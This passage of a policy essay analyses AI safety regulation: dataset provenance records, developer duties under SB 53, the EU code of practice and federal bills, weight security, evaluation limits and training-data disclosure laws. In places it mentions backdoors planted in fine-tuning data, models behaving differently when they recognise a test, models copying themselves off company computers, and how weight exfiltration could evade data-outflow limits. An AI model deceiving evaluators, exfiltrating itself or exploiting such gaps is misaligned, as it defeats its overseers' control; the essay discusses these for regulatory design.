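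Even a truthful file doesn't prove that the dialogues are safe, because a labeller could have planted a backdoor while following every recorded step. The developer would still need to screen the data. If it later found a problem, the file would show which other dialogues to examine.

### Where records fail

Companies often write their records long after doing the work. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that dataset documentation turns messy, improvised choices into a tidy story, hiding the points where someone could have chosen differently. A more basic problem for inspectors is that the vendor may have guessed or invented late records. One remedy is to make vendors send a hash of their logs to an independent body every month. This wouldn't prove that the logs were true, but it would show that they existed when the hash was sent and that nobody had changed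 them since.

The origin of old web data may be impossible to trace. A crawler's log might give an address and a date, but the page could have been a copy of something written elsewhere, and the original site may be gone. A law that banned all data of unknown origin would exclude much of the older web and tempt creators to make up an origin. The law should instead let creators write "unknown", make them state how much of the dataset this covers, and require extra screening for that part. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) similarly advises creators to state the licence terms, even if they can only write "unclear".

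Merged datasets are harder to trace because each one may contain several others. According to *OpenDataArena* (2025), very little fine-tuning data is completely new. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) traced the sources of 83 popular datasets and ended up with 430 datasets joined by 971 links. One of them, Caco-1.3M, had inherited about 38% of the questions in the mathematics test Omni-Math, although its makers had never added the test themselves. The same could happen with a safety test, and a model trained on the answers might then pass without being safe.

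Researchers can sometimes trace a dataset's sources afterwards. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) traced the sources of 1.45 million training problems with checkable answers, leaving fewer than 1% unidentified. This kind of tracing finds the dataset a problem came from, but it can't establish whether the problem's author gave permission or who checked the answer, and it would be much harder for private data. A law could require each creator to list the datasets it used directly, with version numbers, and keep a source tag on every item. If every creator did this, a developer could trace an item back one dataset at a time.

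For synthetic data, which may have no human author, GB/T 45652 requires a record of the AI service's provider and version, the date of collection and an identifier for the data. This is sensible because it lets developers look for everything a model generated if someone later finds that the model had a hidden fault. The record should also include the prompts and any source text, to show whether the model invented a dialogue from a one-line prompt or rewrote a real patient's conversation with a doctor, which still needs the patient's permission.

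These duties would burden small creators. Arda and colleagues report that people created more than 32,000 datasets a month on Hugging Face in 2025. If each dataset required two hours of paperwork, the total would be more than 64,000 hours a month, or the full-time work of about 400 people. Even among researchers who submitted datasets to NeurIPS in 2025, 16% had trouble, mainly with hosting and with producing the Croissant file.

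AI can do some of the paperwork. When Arda and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 draft entries from dataset papers, 83% of the reviewers' ratings were "fully correct". But a model can't supply a collection date if nobody recorded it. For small free datasets, the hosting site could ask for a contact, the sources, the dates and the licence when someone uploads the data, and accept "unknown" for any of them. Only commercial suppliers and creators in the sensitive categories would need the full vendor's file.

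### Direct duties or duties in contracts

A law can impose these duties on dataset creators directly, or require developers to impose them through contracts. GB/T 45654 relies on contracts for purchased data and bars the service provider from using the data without the supplier's commitments. GB/T 45674 addresses its requirements directly to the labelling organiser.

Contracts work across borders, because a developer in California can refuse to pay a vendor in Kenya that won't share its logs. The developer also knows what the data is for and can ask for suitable checks. But contracts only help if the developer wants to check the data. A developer in a hurry may accept a vague promise, and a small one may be unable to demand more from a large vendor. If 30 developers buy the same dialogues, each may spend two weeks tracing 1,000 of them, when one shared check would be enough. Contracts also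 don't cover datasets that people download without signing anything.

A legal duty placed directly on dataset vendors lets a regulator inspect each vendor once, on behalf of all its customers, and fine it for false records. It also makes recalls much more reliable, because a vendor has a commercial reason to keep quiet about a fault and its contracts may not require it to tell past customers.

Commercial vendors should therefore have direct duties to keep the file, give it to buyers and report faults. Developers should have a matching duty not to train on purchased data that comes without a file, which would put pressure on foreign vendors that the regulator can't reach to supply one. For free datasets with incomplete records, the developer should do the missing checks itself and keep the results.

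## Safety duties for model developers

A model trained on clean, well-documented data can still be unsafe, so a safety law also needs duties for model developers. Lawmakers have tried five ways of writing these duties, which differ most in who decides how safe a model must be.

| Form of duty | Example | What the developer must do | Who decides what is safe enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric result | China's GB/T 45654 | Reach a 90% pass rate on the model's answers | The standard's drafters |
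| Self-written plan | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The developer |
| Statutory duty with a code of practice | EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, by following the code or in another adequate way | The developer first, then the European Commission's AI Office |
| Reasonable care | California's vetoed SB 1047, negligence law | Take the precautions that a careful developer would take | A court, usually after the harm |
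| Approval before release | The MONITOR Act, a US Senate bill | Get permission to release the model | A regulator |

### A pass rate for answers

The Chinese standard requires at least 90% of a model's answers to test questions to be free of the listed risks. This gives developers a clear target and is a reasonable way to control common, fairly mild faults such as insults.

A pass rate on test questions is a poor way to control dangerous answers, because users can keep asking. If a tenth of a model's answers to requests for a poison recipe would help a poisoner, and each attempt is independent, someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one useful answer. The pass rate also counts an insult the same as a working recipe. And a developer that knows the test questions can train its model to answer those well without fixing its answers to similar ones.

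### Plans that developers write for themselves

California's SB 53 sets no pass rate, but it requires a safety framework that addresses catastrophic risks, which the law defines as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. According to METR, an incident counts only if the model helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft by itself, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The death of the 16-year-old who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide would not count.

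The framework must describe what level of dangerous ability the developer is looking for, how it tests for that ability, and what safeguards it applies. It must also describe how the developer uses the results to decide whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Finally, it must cover outside evaluators, the security of model weights, the response to safety incidents, and how managers make sure staff follow the framework.

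For most of these topics, the law only requires a description. For example, a developer must describe its approach to using outside evaluators and state in its model report to what extent they were involved, but the law appears to allow it to use none.

The model report, due with each new or substantially changed model, summarises the risk assessments, their results and the other steps the developer took to follow its framework. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* allows a developer to redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

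Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If a developer makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

New York's RAISE Act is very similar but requires a more detailed framework and faster incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly outside audit from 2028, which checks whether the developer followed the required procedures but not whether its models are safe.

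### Weak promises and the case for transparency

*California SB 53* (2025) states in its findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. But findings only explain a law's purpose, so a developer that publishes a weak framework and follows it has met its duty under the framework rules, even if a more careful company would have done far more.

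The law also gives developers a reason to promise little. Suppose one company promises to stop training if its model passes a particular virology test, while another promises to "consider appropriate measures". If both models pass the test and both companies carry on, only the first has clearly broken its framework and risks a fine. Even the first company could have rewritten its promise beforehand, as long as it published its reasons. OpenAI had already said in its 2025 framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

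Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a campaign group, and many other organisations asked Congress in a September letter to Senate leaders to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. They argued that neither the public nor lawmakers have any meaningful insight into whether companies keep their own commitments.

The best case for SB 53 comes from the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, explains the reasoning. Lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. Since companies have most of the technical knowledge, the law lets them design their own safety practices and requires them to publish evidence about the results. Government bodies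 then check the companies' claims, and lawmakers can use the evidence to write better rules.

Politics mattered too. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that state bills moved from liability towards transparency partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

Starting with transparency was sensible in 2025, and it has one clear advantage over having no law: once every large developer has published a framework, anyone can see whose is weakest. But the argument for waiting has become much weaker. *Trust but Verify* itself says that once-hypothetical risks, such as models breaking into outside databases, are now documented, and it describes SB 53 as a first step.

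A regulator could fix much of the problem by setting minimum contents for the frameworks. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, would have required a new official in the Commerce Department to set the minimum within 180 days and review it every year. A law could also require developers to get the regulator's agreement before weakening a promise about a model they have already released.

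### The EU's code of practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The code of practice breaks these duties into a long list of steps. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, but Meta has not.

A company that signs the code must first write a framework and share it with the AI Office. The framework covers three of the broad dangers in SB 53 (weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control) and adds harmful manipulation. It must explain how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable and who inside the company is responsible for each part of the work.

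The code is much more specific than SB 53 about testing. METR reports that, under the code, evaluators should have enough staff, computing power and information, which may include details of the training data. They may also need to see the model's internal calculations and test a version with few or no safeguards. Such tests can show what information, for example about viruses, a user could get by bypassing the safeguards. The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days before release. A developer that released a major model every two months would therefore have evaluators at work almost half the time.

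Companies should normally bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model, and at least every six months afterwards for their most capable ones. They can skip the evaluation for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. That exception is risky, because the company may need the evaluation to find out whether the new model is as safe.

The company must state which attackers it will protect its model weights from. These must include at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a government. Under the code, insiders include any model that tries to copy itself off the company's computers, which seems wise after the break-in at Hugging Face.

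Before putting the model on the EU market, the company sends the AI Office a model report describing the model's design and abilities, the risk assessment, the work of any outside evaluators and the safeguards. The report must also justify the company's conclusion that the remaining risks are acceptable, which gives the AI Office a specific argument to challenge. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement.

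The public gets less information than it does in California, because companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The best arrangement would combine the two approaches by requiring companies to give the regulator a full justification and publish a version of it.

### Reasonable care

SB 1047 would instead have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. Developers would also have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut a model down, but following a weak plan would not have been enough to meet the reasonable care standard. The state's Attorney General could have sued developers.

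The main complaint about the duty was that developers of a general-purpose technology could hardly know what the bill expected of them. Myrow quoted Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, making this argument in *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI*, a radio report from before the 2024 veto. Ng thought the bill would pay for a lot of lawyers without making AI safer. In his veto message, Newsom instead objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

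Negligence law already requires reasonable care from most businesses. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, the American judge Learned Hand suggested a way to decide what care is reasonable. Under the modern form of his test, a company should take a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the precaution's cost, P is how much it lowers the probability of harm, and L is the size of the harm.

The formula works well for barges because they often break loose and insurers know roughly how often. For AI catastrophes, nobody knows P, the probability of harm. If a $10 million safeguard lowers the probability of a $100 billion harm by one in a thousand, it is worth $100 million and the developer should clearly pay for it. If it lowers the probability by one in a million, it is worth only $100,000. Experts could sincerely defend either probability estimate in court.

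Negligence cases also come too late. A company can't pay damages that exceed everything it owns, and the victims of an engineered virus might never prove which model helped to make it.

A duty of care is still useful alongside published plans, because courts can hold a whole industry to a higher standard than its usual practice. In 1932, Hand's court found the owners of two tugboats liable for not having working radios, which would have warned them of a storm, even though few tugs carried radios at the time. Someone harmed by an AI model could compare the developer's framework with stricter ones from its rivals, and argue that even the best framework in the industry was too weak. A developer would therefore gain less by promising little in its framework.

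The July text of the FRONTIER Act uses a weaker test, under which safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and an expected harm of $10 billion, and a safeguard costing $100 million would halve the harm. Negligence law would require the safeguard because it would prevent $5 billion in expected harm. The FRONTIER test would not, because the model's benefits already exceed its risks. Drafters who want to weigh costs and benefits should apply the comparison to each safeguard, not to the model as a whole.

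### Specific rules or broad principles

Ng's complaint is part of an older argument about how precise a law should be. *From Principles to Rules* describes a range between broad principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", and specific rules, such as a requirement to test for dangerous abilities with a named procedure. Rules make it clearer to companies what they must do and are cheaper for regulators to enforce than principles. But rules go out of date and adapt less well to new problems, and companies may follow them without thinking about safety.

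The paper recommended that governments start mainly with principles, supervise closely how developers apply them, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. The law would then become more specific over time. The most important assumptions behind this advice are that safety practices are still new, that developers are best placed to improve them but don't have the same interests as the public, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The advice also assumes that developers can cope with some uncertainty, which is more plausible for companies with $500 million in revenue than for the small ones Ng was worried about.

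The duty to protect model weights is a good test of this advice, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A legislature could write the duty in either of these ways.

| Type | Wording |
|---|---|
| Principle | A developer must protect its model weights from theft, to a standard that matches the harm a thief could do with them. |
| Rule | A developer must encrypt stored weights, allow access only to named staff, have two people approve every copy, and let no more than 10 gigabytes a day leave the computers that hold the weights. |

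An inspector could check compliance with most of the rule within a few days, but the developer and the regulator could argue for months about what standard the principle requires for the harm.

The limit on outgoing data shows how a rule can fail. The weights of a 400-billion-parameter model take up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes each, so under a limit of 10 gigabytes a day a thief would need 80 days to copy them out, which leaves plenty of time for someone to notice. But developers have learned to compress weights to half a byte each with only a modest loss of quality, which cuts the time to 20 days. Computers that answer users also can't stay within the limit, because a service that produces a trillion tokens a day sends out 4,000 gigabytes of text, at about four bytes per token. The rule would need to exempt those computers, which also hold the weights.

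The principle avoids both problems and covers attacks the drafters did not foresee. But a developer can claim that almost any level of security is good enough until a theft proves otherwise.

SB 53 is weaker than either version. It requires a developer to describe its security practices and follow them, but sets no minimum. The EU code is a good compromise because it specifies which attackers a developer must defend against and lets the developer choose the defences. But its minimum is too low because it leaves out foreign intelligence services, which are the most capable thieves and have strong reasons to steal a frontier model.

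Lawmakers should move towards rules for protecting model weights sooner than the paper's general advice suggests. Computer security is a much older field than AI safety, and measures such as encryption and two-person approval are unlikely to become useless. A law could require these basic measures by name and cover the rest with a principle. Principles are still better for tests of dangerous abilities, because a test procedure written into law this year may be far too easy for next year's models.

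### Why no test shows that a model is safe enough

Developers have no agreed test that gives a reliable answer, which complicates all five kinds of duty. One reason for the lack is that testing can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but can't easily prove that it doesn't. Testers may miss an ability because they prompted the model badly or gave up too early. A result also stops applying if somebody later connects the model to a search engine or fine-tunes it.

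Some of the most relevant experiments are so expensive that few developers would run them for every release. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model helps beginners grow a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus. If 10% succeed without the model and 20% succeed with it, the model has doubled the success rate. But with 20 people in each group, that means about two successes against four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of confidence, the developer would need about 200 people in each group, all working in a laboratory for weeks.

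Rare failures are even harder to rule out. As with harmful documents in a dataset, confirming a rate below one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure. At that rate, a service that handles a billion requests a day could still fail almost a thousand times a day. The trials would also have to resemble real use, which is hard to achieve because attackers look for requests that the testers didn't try.

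Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models have become better at telling tests from real use. A model may therefore do well on a test only because it recognised that it was being tested.

Even perfect measurements would not settle how much risk the public should accept. If a model raises the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic by one in 100,000 but speeds up cancer research, no experiment can determine whether to release it. SB 53 leaves that choice to the developer. An approval system gives it to a public body, which is a good reason to consider one even though the tests are poor.

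### Approval before release

CSIS recalls that OpenAI openly called for licences for powerful models a few years ago, before US politics turned against regulation. Senator Adam Schiff brought the idea back to Congress on 3 December 2026 with the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Officially, that approach is the voluntary early-access scheme of June 2026. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the president's order behind the scheme expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

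MeriTalk also describes a narrower approval bill, the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before its first release, and again after substantial modifications. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations.

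If the agency missed its deadline, however, the developer could go ahead. This protects companies from indefinite delays, but an understaffed agency would approve models by default. Refusing approval by default would let the same agency block useful models for months. A better rule would let the agency extend the deadline if it gave specific safety reasons, and let the developer appeal quickly to a court.

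The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same problem about a proposed federal framework. It warns that approval would have force only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It also questions the plan to build a private industry of assessors from scratch, since there are only about five frontier companies and government testers could be faster and more independent.

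Approval before release also doesn't cover a company's internal use of a model. A law should therefore require approval, or at least an outside assessment, before the company's staff use the model widely.

### The three main bills in Congress

The main federal proposals are the MONITOR Act, the revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

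| | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Approval before release | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Government safety standards, before internal use as well as release |
| Further powers | None reported | None reported | Limits on the growth of capabilities, required human oversight, emergency orders to halt |

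The FRONTIER Act relies most on outside judgement. In the July version, the regulator would license private assessors, approve their methods, and revoke an assessor's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this approach, praised the bill for not fixing any single test in law. That is an advantage because tests go out of date quickly. The main risk is that assessors will compete for customers by being easy to satisfy, and the threat of losing a licence may not deter them if failures are rare.

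The July version also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development, but only in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Even Fathom wanted the government to be able to act earlier, when an assessor finds a gap in a company's safeguards. A model may copy itself or help an attacker before anyone can show that a catastrophe is imminent.

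The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three. It would let CAISI require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources that go into developing them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight of the work, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed outsiders. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that the bill would require safety frameworks and impose fines on companies that broke the rules.

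The bill's biggest weakness is its timetable. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the president signed the bill in March 2027, companies would not have to meet most of its requirements until September 2028.

Other bills would also require developers to keep a working off switch, as SB 1047 would have. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes one that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut off a covered system after an incident. Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but it might not have applied to that case. The break-in began in a test of an unreleased model, and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing.

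Some of the companies now want more regulation too. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for a law that would go well beyond SB 53. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the outline includes risk assessments before training or internal use, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing down was not enough, and wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

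These bills will all be hard to pass. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has encouraged companies to police themselves and has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January and at least 259 of the 435 House seats. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. So far, only one Republican has signed on to the SAFE AI Act.

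## Public summaries of training data

Safety frameworks and model reports cover how a developer tests and protects its models. Developers must also publish a description of their training data under California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, and Article 53 of the EU AI Act. The EU duty began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it for the first year. Both requirements mainly help copyright holders, people whose personal details may be in the data, and customers choosing between products. A few of the details that developers must publish are also relevant to safety.

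### California's twelve items

A developer must post its summary online before each release or substantial modification. This applies to anything released since the start of 2022. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy that excerpts a court ruling, lists the twelve topics the summary must cover.

| Item | Whom it mainly helps | Possible use for safety |
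|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Copyright holders | Shows whether the developer used a dataset that later turned out to be faulty |
| 2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose | Customers | Little |
| 3. Number of data points, which may be a range | Customers | Little |
| 4. Types of data points | Customers | May reveal a specialised subject such as virology |
| 5. Whether the data is protected by copyright, trademark or patent | Copyright holders | None |
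| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Copyright holders | Shows that outside suppliers were involved |
| 7. Whether it includes personal information | People in the data | Warns that the model might repeat private details |
| 8. Whether it includes aggregate consumer information | People in the data | Little |
| 9. Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose | Customers | Could show what harmful material the developer removed |
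| 10. When the data was collected | Copyright holders | Shows whether a crawl took place while poisoned pages were online |
| 11. When the developer first used the data | Customers | Helps to match a faulty dataset to a model |
| 12. Whether the developer used synthetic data | Customers | Warns that the model may have inherited another model's faults |

Item 9 matters most for safety, but a developer could arguably satisfy it by writing only that it filtered the data to improve quality and safety. The developer would not have to say whether it had searched for abuse images or removed papers on dangerous viruses, or how much its filters had missed.

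The law's definition of training includes testing, validating and fine-tuning, according to ETO AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, so the summary should also cover the small datasets used to teach a model how to behave.

### The EU's template

California lets developers write their summaries in any form, but the EU makes them fill in a template. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has three parts: general information, data sources and data processing.

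In the general part, the developer gives the types of data, their approximate size, the languages and the latest collection date. The size ranges are very wide. For text, the developer ticks a box for less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Anthropic reported "more than 10 trillion tokens" for Claude Opus 5, which is the top box, so the true figure could be 11 trillion or 100 trillion.

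The amount of detail about sources depends on where the data came from.

| Origin | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Free public datasets | Names and links for "large" ones, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | That it has such licences, and the type of data (text, images and so on) |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
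| Its own web crawling | The crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| Its users | Which services the data came from |
| Other AI models | The models' names if they are on the market, otherwise a description |
| Anything else, including labelling it commissioned | A description in prose |

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used. Suppose a developer used 10 trillion tokens from public text datasets, including a collection of 100,000 virology papers at 10,000 tokens each. The collection would be 1 billion tokens, or 0.01% of the total, so the developer wouldn't have to name it. The domain list would also omit many sources. If a crawler took text from 20 million domains, the list would leave out 18 million of them, probably including most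 small specialist sites.

The template also reveals the least about private data, although fine-tuning data from an outside contractor is one of the easier places to plant a backdoor. A developer could buy all its fine-tuning dialogues from one badly run vendor without the public learning the vendor's name. The Commission limited these disclosures to protect trade secrets, which is a reasonable aim, but the limits make the public summary little use for tracing a fault to its supplier.

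Only one item in the template is plainly about safety. It requires developers to describe in general terms how they keep illegal content, such as child abuse images and terrorist material, out of the training data. Dangerous biology papers are usually legal, so this item doesn't cover them. The instructions also exclude "data selection practices", so a developer could classify a virology filter as one and leave it out of the summary.

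A developer that keeps training a model on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish their first summary. If they can't recover old information without disproportionate effort, they may leave a gap as long as they explain why.

### What developers have published

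Small developers complied with the EU rule first. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a January 2026 search that found four summaries, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. The search found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

The researchers divided the template into 242 checks, such as whether the developer had given a contact address. One evaluator scored each check 0, 0.5 or 1 and gave more weight to the important ones, and a second evaluator reviewed the scores. "Transparency" combined clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. "Usefulness" measured how easily readers could obtain and understand the document.

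| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A (93%) | A+ (97%) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, a Polish open project | B+ (88%) | C+ (71%) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ (87%) | A (95%) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | B+ (83%) | B+ (86%) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D (33%) | F (25%) |

Microsoft did not label its document as an EU summary, so the low grade may be slightly unfair. But the document lacked whole sections, and Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data by stating that it follows privacy law.

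These grades measure how well a developer filled in the form. The evaluators couldn't check whether the answers were true because they had no access to the training data. A developer can also get a high grade while revealing very little. Bria reported that it trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires hardly any detail, and it scored 100% for transparency in six of the eight sections. A developer that had licensed a whole archive of virology journals could score just as high.

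The study does show that producing a summary is manageable. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (March 2026), the same researchers argued that if small teams could produce one, well-funded companies could too. OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not done so. The researchers suspected that these companies were taking advantage of the year in which the duty applied but the Commission could not enforce it. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI and Google had instead published very brief descriptions in the documents accompanying their new models.

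Most of the leading companies published summaries around the time enforcement began. Maynard counted eleven models from seven developers in *EU AI Act training transparency*, now including Google, Meta and OpenAI, but still found nothing in the required form from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. In August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that Anthropic and Mistral had published theirs. The lab, where two of the study's three authors work, has since found 80 summaries, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency* page. Some of the increase must come from new models and longer searching, but the timing suggests that companies responded much more to the threat of fines than to the duty to publish.

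In late August, the AI Office also sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor joined the Office's informal talks on compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

Many of the new summaries are vague, incomplete or hard to find. The AI Accountability Lab found Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's summaries almost by accident, and OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act. A law could easily fix this by requiring developers to file every summary on one public website.

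*AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (PYMNTS, 2026) found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's California disclosures described their data in broad terms, without details of particular datasets. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that OpenAI's statement describes the data for its systems together and dates the start of collection to about 2018. If a 2021 dataset turned out to contain poisoned documents, nobody could tell from this statement which of OpenAI's models, if any, had trained on it.

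Training data was already among the subjects developers disclosed least about before AB 2013 took effect. Orr cites the December 2025 edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they publish and found that developers were especially secretive about how they acquired their data and what it was like. A later edition may show some improvement in Europe, but California's broad statements would probably not raise the scores much.

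### Following one question through the levels of disclosure

Whether a summary is detailed enough depends on what somebody wants to find out. A biosecurity researcher, for example, might want to know whether a model was trained on papers about making viruses more dangerous. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* separates descriptions of data (level 1) from access to the data (level 2), and divides each level further.

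| Level | What the developer provides | What the researcher learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | Types of source, size and filtering | Whether the developer says it removed such papers |
| 1b. Supply chain information | Suppliers, licences and origins | Whether a collection known to contain such papers was a source |
| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no for any document submitted | Whether a particular paper was in the data |
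| 2b. Subset access | Part of the data | Whether any such papers are in that part |
| 2c. Full access | All of the data | Whether any paper the researcher can recognise was in the data |

AB 2013 and the EU template both stay at level 1. Even a good answer at that level leaves the researcher unsure whether the model was trained on dangerous material. If the developer names a large biology archive as a source, the dangerous papers in it may have been included, or a filter may have removed them all.

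Membership access would let a researcher check whether particular documents were in the training data. If the researcher asked about 500 papers drawn at random from a list of hazardous ones, and the truthful answer was no for each, the researcher could be 95% confident that the developer had used fewer than 0.6% of the papers on the list. But the training data might still include a hazardous method from one of those papers, because a review article or a student's thesis that is not on the list could describe it too.

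A random sample of the data would be much less useful, because hazardous papers are rare. If there were 10,000 of them among 10 billion documents, a sample of 4,000 would have a 0.4% chance of containing at least one. The developer could instead hand over every document that contains certain biological terms. Full access would let the researcher choose the terms, but a developer could safely give it only to a trusted inspector, since the data might include hazardous papers.

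The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, makes the safety case for AB 2013 in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). It argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that without transparency nobody can tell whether a developer has done so. The second claim is slightly overstated, because testers can learn something by asking the model about virology. More importantly, AB 2013 doesn't require developers to say whether they have removed such data.

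### Three gaps between disclosure and safety

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* calls this mismatch between a law's goal and the information it requires the "specification gap." For example, someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on their medical records needs a way to check whether those records are in the training data, but both laws require only a general statement about personal information.

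An enforcement gap exists when a company must disclose information but no one makes it do so truthfully. The paper compares training-data summaries with American food labels, which inspired some of the early proposals for them. In 1994, US regulators found that 48% of sampled products gave wrong amounts of vitamins A and C, and they later stopped random checks. California's AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and sets no penalty of its own. The state would probably have to rely on its general law against unfair business practices, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

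A company that names a dataset of pirated books gives the books' writers evidence for a lawsuit. The lawsuit could cost far more than the penalty for a vague answer, so the company may choose to be vague and risk the penalty. Vague answers also leave out safety information, because the list of sources that would help a copyright lawyer would also help someone trace poisoned data. Popular AI reports that California's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor and enforce the law, and that funding might make vague answers riskier.

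Even if every summary were accurate, there would still be a gap between disclosure and its effect, the last one the paper identifies. Few customers will read a long list of datasets, and those who do will have no better alternative if every good model trains on most of the web. Companies may also change what they report without changing what they do. After US law required food makers to declare sesame, more of them listed it as an ingredient, since they were unlikely to be punished for over-reporting. A developer could similarly declare that all its datasets may contain personal information and copyrighted works.

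The paper suggests writing disclosures for journalists, academics and charities, who can explain them to everyone else. This would help with copyright, privacy and bias, where the people affected can complain or sue. It would help less with catastrophic risks, because a customer who wants a chatbot to write emails has little reason to avoid one that might also help a stranger grow a virus. Somebody other than customers has to act on that information.

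### The legal challenge to AB 2013

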